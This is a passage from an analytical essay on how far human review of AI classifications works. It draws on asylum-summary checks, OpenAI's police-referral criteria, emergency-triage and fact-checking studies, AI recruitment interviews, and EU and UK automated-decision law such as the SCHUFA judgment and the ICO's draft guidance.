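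Home Office specialists checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from the department's replies to information requests that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that failed or raised questions went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Counting only those 30 as failures lowers the rate to 15%. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports a 9% failure rate in the department's pilot.

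The pilot and the later checks used different tests, so these rates are hard to compare. In the pilot, a summary failed if it was inaccurate or was missing information. In the later checks, it failed if the specialist did not find it useful for getting oriented in the case, or scored it 2 or below for consistency. The specialists also scored relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone could not make a summary fail. The 22% may therefore exclude some summaries that read well but omit something important.

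Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that the Home Office checked 0.3% of the summaries produced in those months. The department has not disclosed the total, so the estimate assumes about 70,000 summaries, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month.

If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the estimated first-stage failure rate is between about 17% and 28%, whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000. The small percentage checked therefore matters little for measuring errors. But checking 203 summaries can protect at most 203 claimants. If the other summaries failed at a rate of 15% to 22%, more than 10,000 were faulty, and the claimants they described depended on a caseworker to notice the errors.

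The Home Office maintains that caseworkers are an adequate safeguard. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions, and that the AI tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information and "cannot be used in isolation". The spokesperson also said that the department monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. Ministers say caseworkers still read every document. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) likewise presents the tools as an aid. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, the evaluation found that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case with no apparent effect on the quality of decisions.

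If every caseworker reads the whole transcript, a bad summary should do much less harm. Illingworth doubts that they do, because the 23 minutes saved were previously spent on the transcript. That was a 32% saving, so the average must have fallen from about 72 minutes to 49. The saving is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that anyone skipped pages, since people can read a long document faster when they already know its outline.

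The finding about the quality of decisions is also weaker than it looks, because the pilot tested how caseworkers decide with summaries that specialists had already checked. The specialists read every summary and removed the faulty 9% before caseworkers could use them, according to a Home Office answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page. Since the rollout, caseworkers have also been using unchecked summaries.

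Claimants could catch many of the omissions, because they know what they said. They can correct the record of the interview, but they don't see the summary, and the department doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI. In the pilot, the summaries didn't show which part of the transcript each statement came from, so a caseworker with doubts had to search the transcript. Adding references to the transcript and showing the summary to the claimant would give the caseworker evidence that didn't come from the tool.

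### Tumbler Ridge: reviewers bound by an earlier rule

As far as public reports show, the people who reviewed the Canadian user's account in June 2025 did so in time and had more information than the flag alone. But they may not have been free to refer the case to the police, because OpenAI's criterion required credible and imminent planning.

That criterion was written before the reviewers saw the account. A reviewer could be worried about a user but, applying the criterion faithfully, not refer the account to the police because the conversations mentioned no target, weapon or date. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because people about to commit violence may not discuss such details with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company would now refer the same account. If so, equally careful reviewers would reach opposite results from the same conversations under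 the old and new criteria, and better training in the old criterion would not have changed the outcome.

Other readings are possible. The managers who reportedly decided against a referral may have agreed with the criterion or judged the risk to be low. The company also has an interest in blaming a rule it has already changed.

O'Leary also made the statement in hindsight, and warning signs look clearer to people who know what happened next. A fairer test would give a large set of old accounts, including this one, to reviewers who don't know the outcome, and count how many they would refer to the police under each set of criteria. A loose enough criterion can catch any one known case, so it also matters how many other people reviewers would refer under it.

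Suppose a company reviews 10,000 accounts for violent content, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict criterion, it refers 100 accounts to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser one, it refers 2,000, including four of the five. The looser criterion adds three attackers and 1,897 people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 632 mistaken referrals for each additional attacker.

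Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent a mass shooting, but a referral may not prevent one. The police may find no grounds to act, or may take too long to find the four serious cases among 2,000. The company has still given the police private conversations, and officers may turn up at the home of a novelist or a teenager in distress. If users expect this, some will stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, and the company will lose both the warning and the chance to direct them to help. The real numbers could be much better or worse than these. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure does not show how many were justified.

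A fixed rule also protects users, whose privacy would otherwise depend on which employee happened to read their conversations. An organisation can keep the rule and still allow exceptions. A reviewer who thinks the rule gives the wrong answer could pass the case to someone with the authority to depart from it, who would record the reason for whichever decision they made. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction, with mental health and behavioural experts now helping it assess difficult cases. This works only if those experts can depart from the rule as well as help apply it.

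### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Each of these failures might have a local remedy, such as more doctors, better summaries or a different criterion, but Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the problem is general. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills, on human oversight of software used by governments. Human oversight here means a person's judgement at the moment the software makes a prediction or decision. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the discretion of staff, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

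Green first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. An organisation can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Some laws let people request a human review after an automated decision, but this puts the burden on someone who may already have been harmed and may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

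Green argues that staff who have real discretion often use it badly. Laboratory studies found that people followed inaccurate advice and discounted accurate advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The officers could compare the faces themselves, so their errors seem to reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of evidence.

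According to Green, none of the policies that call for meaningful oversight defines it, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that most high-stakes settings already allow staff to disagree, but that there is little sign this improves outcomes.

The second claim is that if review doesn't work, promising it makes a flawed tool look acceptable and shifts the blame for errors to front-line staff. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing on the grounds that judges keep their discretion. Allegheny County said its child-welfare tool would have few if any unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their own judgement. Northpointe, which developed the widely debated risk tool COMPAS, acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes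 and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate.

A recent Home Office answer fits this pattern. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the department made sure that caseworkers did not receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. The minister's written reply, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), began with the "Human in the Loop" principle and said that caseworkers could not use the tool to decide a claim. That opening addressed who makes the decision rather than the accuracy of the summaries.

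The evidence supports the first claim if it means that reviewers often fail and that an organisation should not assume its own will succeed, but not if it means that people cannot correct software. Green mentions an exception, the Allegheny hotline workers, who overrode many wrong scores. In later field experiments, bail judges and admissions officers kept much of their own judgement. The bail and sentencing studies also showed that not every override is a mistake.

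The evidence for the second claim is largely what courts, agencies and vendors wrote. Their statements show that they used human discretion to justify the tools, but not that anyone would have rejected the tools without that justification. PxDx is perhaps a clearer example than Green's, because in court Cigna pointed to its doctors to argue that it had kept a promise of medical judgement.

The strongest reply to Green is that much of a reviewer's success depends on working conditions, which an organisation can change. The hotline workers, for example, had much more information than the score alone. An insurer could give its doctors the patient's file, limit how many claims each one handles in a day, and send appeals to someone outside the company. These changes cost money, and PxDx saved money largely by doing without them.

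Green's own proposal would still allow agencies to use the software with human review, under certain conditions. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the software suits the decision and give evidence that the planned form of review works. The public would then have to review and approve the explanation before the agency could use the software. An agency that could not show that human review works and that the software improves human decisions would have to decide without the software.

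A written justification can become as much of a formality as a doctor's signature, and an agency may have little evidence about its reviewers before they have used the tool. It can get some from a trial that puts no live case at risk. The agency gives wrong labels to 100 old cases with known answers, mixes them with correctly labelled ones and has reviewers work through them all at their normal pace. If the reviewers correct 60 of the 100 wrong labels, the true correction rate is probably between 50% and 70%, so about four in ten wrong labels would remain uncorrected even if every case were reviewed in time. Running the trial once at 12 minutes a case and once at 35 seconds would show how many more errors reviewers catch with the extra time.

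## When does giving the classification more authority lead to better decisions?

A trial on old cases can also show that review makes decisions worse, because reviewers change more correct labels than incorrect ones. If all errors are equally serious, the agency would then do better to let the labels take effect, at least until it finds better reviewers or improves the current ones' working conditions.

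### The case for following the label

People make many mistakes when they triage without software. Most American emergency nurses use a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments, which compared each patient's assigned level with the care they turned out to need. The level was wrong in 32.2% of visits. It was usually too urgent, but in 3.3% of visits, or about 176,000, it was not urgent enough. About a third of patients who needed a life-saving intervention were not assigned the most urgent level. Nurses also undertriaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients. The audit judged these decisions in hindsight, so nurses could not have avoided every error, but hindsight alone does not explain the racial gap because it applied to all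 patients.

Nurses also have only three to five minutes to weigh a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a study from China.

Clinicians often disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, asked three doctors and three nurse practitioners to rate patients' home readings, such as blood pressure and weight, on a four-level scale. Two clinicians rating the same reading chose the same level only 60% of the time. One clinician called 0.8% of readings emergencies, and another called 16% emergencies. Each clinician also rated 20 of the readings several times, and the share rated consistently ranged from 55% to 95%, depending on the clinician.

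Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, compared how well a machine-learning model and more than 500 triage nurses predicted whether the hospital would admit each patient (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*). Over 46,912 visits in autumn 2024, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Of every 1,000 patients the hospital later admitted, the nurses identified 648 and the model 708. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement.

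That last result is the best evidence here for deference, because if a nurse's view adds nothing to the label, overriding the label can only make decisions worse. But the nurses could answer only yes or no, and DHInsights reports that the researchers thought this may have lost some of the nuance in their judgement. Needing admission is also different from needing urgent care. A patient with a broken hip needs a bed but can wait longer than someone with a severe allergic reaction, who may go home the same evening.

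### Raz's test for following an authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out a general test for when to follow an authority. Under his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate for a person if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. A nurse already has reason to get the sickest patients seen first. If she would do that better by following the AI's triage label, the thesis supports following it.

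Raz also argues that a directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, not be added to it as one more consideration. Suppose a label is either "urgent" or "routine" and is right for 90 of 100 patients, while the nurse's own view is right for 80. The label and her view differ for 20 patients, and the label is right for 15 of them. If she feels equally sure in all 20 cases, then for every four labels she overrides, she fixes one error and creates three on average.

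Raz's account can allow an exception for clear mistakes. Someone who adds a column of whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number knows the sum is wrong without redoing it. A nurse who sees level 4 recommended for a grey, sweating patient is in a similar position. But the mistake is usually not clear in this way when a level 3 should have been a level 2.

One objection is that showing that the nurse does her job better by relying on the software may not justify a long wait to the patient, who has to live with the result. A defender can reply that, before anyone knows what is wrong with her, the patient should want, for her own sake, the department to use whichever method is most likely to get her level right.

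This reply works only if the method is more accurate for patients like her. Suppose nurses assign the correct level to 80% of patients in every group. The software does so for only 60% of the one in 20 patients who describe their symptoms in a second language, but for 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, so a nurse who must choose one method for everybody should follow the software. For patients in the small group, the chance of a correct level would fall from 80% to 60%, and the benefit to everyone else gives them no reason of their own to accept that. Basu similarly worries that software will treat a patient's ability to describe an illness in familiar terms as a sign of how much care she needs.

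The reply is weaker still in immigration enforcement. A caseworker who follows a ranking may identify people to remove more reliably, but a migrant who wants to stay does not share that aim. Any justification owed to the migrant must rest on something else, such as the law behind the enforcement and a fair chance to challenge it.

### What happened in three emergency departments

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), Taylor and colleagues compared visits before and after each department introduced the system that recommended level 4 for the woman with stomach pain. Nurses using the system got better at recognising patients who would need admission, surgery or intensive care, according to JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*.

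Levin and colleagues report that the median stay also fell, from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences, they attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The departments handled 9.6% more visits without adding staff or space. But adjustment accounts only for differences that researchers have measured, and the pandemic was changing both staffing and the mix of patients while the departments introduced the tool.

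Nurses could still assign any level they liked, so the results support giving nurses this advice but do not show what would happen if the tool's level took effect automatically. Nurses who usually agreed with the tool did better than those who often departed from it, but this may not be a reason to give the tool more authority. JikGuard reports that Taylor and colleagues cautioned that the first group may simply be better nurses. A hospital could test whether more authority helps by randomly choosing some shifts in which nurses follow the recommendation unless they see a clear mistake.

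### How well do current models triage?

Kim and colleagues collected the clinicians' ratings to test Sentinel, an AI agent that their company, AnsibleHealth, built to sort readings from patients at home. Sentinel runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It looks up a patient's diagnoses, medicines, past readings and hospital visits, then chooses one of four levels, from "emergency", which means contacting the patient within an hour, to "not an issue". Three clinicians rated each of 500 past readings, and at least two of them agreed on 467. Sentinel chose the same level as the majority for 69.4% of these, a more urgent one for 22.5% and a less urgent one for 8.1%.

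Some of the more urgent ratings were probably right. In one case, most of the clinicians considered a weight of 72 kg not an issue. Sentinel found that the patient, an 87-year-old woman with a history of swelling, had left hospital the day before and gained more than 5 kg in about two days, a sign that she was retaining fluid. Two other physicians later rated the case urgent or higher.

Those physicians re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had placed at least two levels above the majority, and after discussion they judged none of them a clear mistake. However, they could see Sentinel's reasoning, which may have swayed them. The study also had no matching check of the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated below the majority. Because the physicians re-examined only cases where Sentinel seemed too cautious, their review could improve its record but not worsen it.

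Whether Sentinel is better than simpler software depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Of the 467 readings, clinicians thought 104 needed action within a day. Fixed rules flagged 250 readings and missed 2 of the 104, while Sentinel flagged 144 and missed 12. Choosing Sentinel avoids 96 false alarms but adds 10 misses. Kim and colleagues prefer that balance because alerts overwhelmed staff in earlier monitoring programmes. But Sentinel does less harm only if a miss is less than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the fixed rules do less harm, provided staff can keep up with the alerts.

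Sentinel also caught 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60% for individual clinicians, when judged against the other clinicians' ratings. The clinicians had no time limit but typically spent only 7 to 28 seconds on a reading, using a prepared summary, so a more thorough review might have done better.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as assistants that talk to patients and can book appointments or request prescriptions. The researchers, who work at Amazon, had another AI play the patient in 1,200 invented scenarios, most of them medically complicated. An assistant passed on triage if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for asking relevant questions, assessing the problem and recommending a suitable level of care.

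Claude Opus 4.8 passed in 88% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 86%, GPT-5.4 in 82% and GPT-5.5 in 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in 36%, and two Qwen3 models in 32%. Assistants often carried out administrative requests without first asking about symptoms. But every model completed the patient's task adequately in at least 93% of conversations, so a clinic that only checked whether appointments were booked would hardly notice the difference in triage.

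These pass rates do not show how many patients would get the right level of care. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged the conversations and were also among the models tested. Clinicians scored 75 of the conversations. Their scores were within one point of the judges' in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on what they were scoring, but one point can separate a pass from a fail.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports much weaker results from six smaller models. Each model read 300 messages to an online medical service and chose between self-care, a routine visit, urgent review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a macro-F1 score of 0.475, where 1 is perfect. This measure gives each category equal weight, so the 26 emergencies counted as much as the 144 self-care messages.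 When two models agreed on self-care, they were usually right, but their agreement on urgent review was unreliable. A clinic that let labels take effect whenever two models agreed would therefore need to test how reliable that agreement is in each category.

Zhou and Li did not test any of the leading models, which can be much better at triage than weaker ones. In PatientAgentBench, Haiku 4.5 passed at triage about half as often as Opus 4.8. Developers have since released stronger models than any these three studies tested, so current systems may triage considerably better.

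### Which cases to automate, and which to assist

Even a very accurate model may do worse than people on some kinds of cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used an experiment to look for the best way to divide fact-checking between people and AI. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 90% of the statements marked 90% were true.

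If the software gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, accepting its more likely answer will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the share of such statements that people judge correctly when they see *x*. Automating is more accurate wherever

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

When the software gave a probability of 50%, its answer was no better than a guess, and people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to accept the software's answer.

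The participants thus under-responded to the AI. They also made less effort when its stated confidence was high, spending about 40% less time on statements marked 100% than on those marked 50%, but they still overrode the confident predictions too often.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of people's under-response to the AI to overconfidence in what they found out themselves. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, so training that helps amateurs may not help professionals.

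In September 2024, the researchers tested five ways of dividing the work on 2,000 new participants. The table adds full automation for comparison.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three broad probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
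| Software alone | 73.3% | None |
| Software when confident, people without the probability for the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Software when confident, people with the probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Automating the cases with confident predictions improved accuracy and more than halved the human work. Because an uncertain prediction gives a person little information, showing people the probability for the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. In this task, the best use of people was to judge the cases with uncertain predictions.

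In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used the same participants' responses to estimate the effect of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The model alone would get 86.4% of statements right, while people who reviewed every statement with its help would get 83.0%. With GPT-4o, the same kind of review would have been slightly more accurate than full automation. The best division of work with GPT-5.6 Sol would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

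This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model as they did to the old one, but they might learn to trust the new one more. The answer key is also imperfect. When the researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key, they found that the key was wrong or ambiguous for 12.

A hospital can't use the fact-checking rule unchanged, because that rule treats missing an urgent patient and flagging a routine one as equally bad. Suppose software estimates that a patient has a 1% chance of being urgent. Labelling her routine without review is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who correctly classifies 90% of urgent patients and 90% of the others is right 90% of the time, so a rule based on accuracy would automate her case.

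The answer changes if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, automating causes an average of 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 units per case. Review causes 0.01 × 0.1 × 19 units from misses and 0.99 × 0.1 from false alarms, or about 0.12 in total, so it prevents about 0.07 units. If a false alarm wastes an hour of staff time, review is better as long as it takes less than about four minutes per case.

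For a patient with a 99% chance of being urgent, acting on the label at once causes 0.01 units of harm, while waiting for the same reviewer's verdict causes about 1.9. The software's confidence score is the same for both patients, but the case for letting it move someone up the queue is much stronger than the case for letting it dismiss someone.

### Better information for recruiters

Software can also improve a decision by giving the reviewer new evidence. The admissions scores mostly summarised what officers could already read in the file. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and reports on their skills. Two of the authors work for micro1, the recruitment platform that developed the AI.

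In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw only the CV and a score based on it, or to one who also saw the interview report. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing whether the recruiter had seen the report. The pass rate was 46% for applicants chosen with the report and 29% for the others. The estimated gain is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could be from about 1 to 34 points.

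The report seems to have helped by checking the skills applicants claimed. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". A human expert who assessed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether applicants had a skill.

That second experiment made the interview part of ordinary hiring for a junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters could concentrate on people who had completed the interview and scored above the platform's threshold, so the label had much more practical authority than in the first experiment. The estimated gain was similar, at 20 points, with a standard error of 11.8. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the extra authority helped, or even to rule out no gain.

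The better shortlists required applicants to spend time talking to the AI, roughly 650 hours in the first experiment alone. About three-quarters of those invited in each experiment never completed the interview, so they dropped out before a recruiter could consider the report. Aka and colleagues found that people who completed it were more likely to report a new job five months later, even if they had failed it, which suggests that many who dropped out were less keen to move. Aka and colleagues also cite another experiment in which requiring an AI interview especially deterred women and the most qualified applicants. As with Raz's test, a recruiter may have good reason to rely on the report even though the process is worse for some applicants.

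### Where more authority helped

Of these studies, only the fact-checking experiment compared human review with labels that took effect automatically. More authority helped when the software was confident, gave accurate probabilities for that kind of case, and did better than people even when they had a search engine. The experiment also counted both kinds of error equally. A hospital or employer would have to check each of these conditions on its own cases, and separately for any group the software might serve badly. In the emergency departments and the first recruitment experiment, decisions improved while people kept the final say.

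Better decisions in these studies did not always mean better results for the people concerned. Aka and colleagues did not measure how well the people hired did their jobs. Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel's ratings with clinicians' opinions, not with what later happened to the patients. The emergency-department tool predicts only what happens during the same visit or hospital stay. If the woman with stomach pain went home from fast track and collapsed two days later, none of the outcomes the tool predicts would reveal the mistake, and her short visit would help lower the median stay.

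## Does the law treat a triage classification as a decision?

Many legal protections against automated sorting apply only to a "decision". Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, restricts significant decisions about people that software makes alone. An organisation therefore has an incentive to describe its triage label as preparation for a decision that a person makes later. If a court accepts this description of a label that kept a patient waiting two hours, Article 22 covers neither the label, because it is not a decision, nor the clinician's later decision, because it is not automated.

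Some laws cover only decisions that software makes alone or nearly alone, so whether they apply depends on what counts as the decision and how much a person contributed to it. Others cover software used for certain purposes, even if a person makes the final decision. As a result, one law can strictly regulate a triage classification that another doesn't cover at all.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

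A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA compares people with others who share certain characteristics to predict whether they will repay. OQ asked to see her data and to have some entries erased. The agency told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

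In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. The scoring was plainly automated. Whether its effect was significant depended on how lenders used the score, and the German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused to lend to a consumer whose score was too low. The court reasoned that because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays a determining role and is itself a decision.

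The court also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score to OQ, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The limits on automated decisions would not apply to the score either, even though it largely determined the outcome. The court called this a gap in legal protection and a way to circumvent Article 22.

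Besides requiring explanations, the ruling means that Article 22 prohibits a score that counts as a decision unless the score is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

### How far SCHUFA reaches into triage

The court did not say how much influence is enough. The finding that low scores almost always led to refusal is close to an agreement rate, which can be high even when a label changes few decisions. A bank that also reads applicants' account statements might have refused most of the same people without the score. The bail judges in Dane County usually agreed with their tool's recommendation, but seeing it changed few of their decisions. A court might find that the judges drew strongly on the tool if it looked at agreement, but probably not if it looked at influence. The recruiter who opens only the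 top 20 of 200 applications is an easier case, since the ranking alone eliminates the other 180.

A German regional court has made influence easier to prove. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth presumed that a company which pays for an agency's scores relies on them decisively, unless there is evidence to the contrary. If courts extended this presumption to triage software, an organisation could rebut it with an experiment like the one in the admissions office, but few have run one.

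It is also uncertain whether SCHUFA covers a hospital or employer that runs its own triage software. The court was worried about a process split between two companies, where the one that dealt with the applicant could not explain the score. A hospital that both sorts and treats patients has less excuse for being unable to explain a classification. But the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on how many companies are involved, and a single organisation can also split its process by having software assign a label and a person sign it off. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that help prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

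### Austria: a score of 403

In October 2023, a customer in Austria applied through a switching service for an energy contract. Within a minute, the supplier sent an email welcoming the customer and another refusing the application on credit grounds. The supplier's system had automatically requested a risk score from KSV1870, a credit agency. The customer said the score was 403, and a later letter from the supplier indicated that its system refused anyone at 400 or above.

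The agency argued that it had only made a recommendation. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, rejected this because the score had been the main and perhaps the only criterion for the refusal. It found that the agency had made an unlawful automated decision, since the agency had no contract with the customer, no consent and no law authorising the decision. It banned the agency from calculating such scores for automated decisions about this customer without consent.

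The supplier had also made an automated decision, but the authority allowed it as necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month. Checking them by hand at 30 minutes each would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time staff, which the authority considered economically unreasonable.

That calculation assumes that staff would have to check every applicant. Suppose the software would refuse one applicant in ten. Reviewing only those 600 would take 300 hours, or about two full-time employees. The authority's reasoning also makes automation easier to justify as an organisation's caseload grows, even though each error in the software then affects more people.

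After the customer complained, the agency reviewed the score by hand and improved it, and the supplier offered a different tariff. By then the customer had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. The authority found that the supplier had respected the right to human intervention, because people can use that right only after a decision has gone against them. Someone whose label puts them at the back of a queue may therefore be harmed before they can use it.

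The Hamburg commissioner's €492,000 fine against a financial company, sometimes mentioned alongside the Austrian case, concerned final decisions. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked, according to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company accepted the fine. The case does not show that the rules on automated decisions cover a preparatory label.

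EU law on this point may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, one of which would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The Austrian supplier would then not need to show that checking by hand was unrealistic.

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it.

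- **Article 22A** defines the terms. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
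- **Article 22B** restricts solely automated significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. They need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or be required or authorised by law.
- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for all solely automated significant decisions. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.
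- **Article 22D** lets a minister specify by regulations, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

For data that is not especially sensitive, the UK moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as the regulator put it in a passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. An employer can let software reject applicants if it provides the safeguards. A hospital faces stricter rules because triage uses health data. Article 22B could stop it from letting triage labels take effect automatically, even if it showed that its software triages better than its nurses.

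The same Act sets different tests for the police and the intelligence services. The police rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. A police force can also omit the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to protect an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an officer had that opportunity, even if the officer never used it.

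### The regulator's draft guidance

The ICO published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) uses a three-part test. A system must make a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and the decision must be solely automated.

The draft defines a decision as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Most triage labels fit this definition because they influence what staff do next. The definition excludes systems that only apply a simple rule a person has already set, such as a shop's payment system that accepts only certain cards. The Home Office might argue that this exclusion covers IPIC, the immigration tool it describes as following written rules. But a tool that weighs many facts about someone to rank their case does more than check a card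 type. The ICO also notes on a companion page that automated decision-making does not require AI or complex algorithms.

For human involvement to be meaningful, the draft says a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
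- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every person, so spot checks are not enough. If an organisation audits 300 of 8,125 unflagged cases, it may learn a good deal about its software, but the decisions in the other 7,825 are still solely automated. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either.

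The involvement also has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. This is the draft's most important point for triage. A nurse who examines a patient and then confirms or changes the recommended level meets this timing rule. If a clinician first sees the patient after a long wait, even a careful examination comes too late to meet the rule, at least for the wait.

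The draft is weaker on the quality of the review. It sets no minimum time for the review and does not clearly require evidence beyond what the software used. A doctor who compares the same two codes the software compared could claim to have considered the data behind the decision. The general requirement of real influence over the outcome might still rule out such a review.

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an algorithmic system that sorts hospital patients into urgency categories by analysing their symptoms, medical history and demographic details. The ICO treats predicting risk as profiling, and using that prediction to triage patients without meaningful human involvement as automated decision-making. In this example, assigning the category that sets a patient's place in the queue is the decision, even though a doctor will make others later.

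This guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it until 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), regulations in force since 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice. The ICO has already applied similar reasoning to employers whose managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates.

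### When a person really does decide

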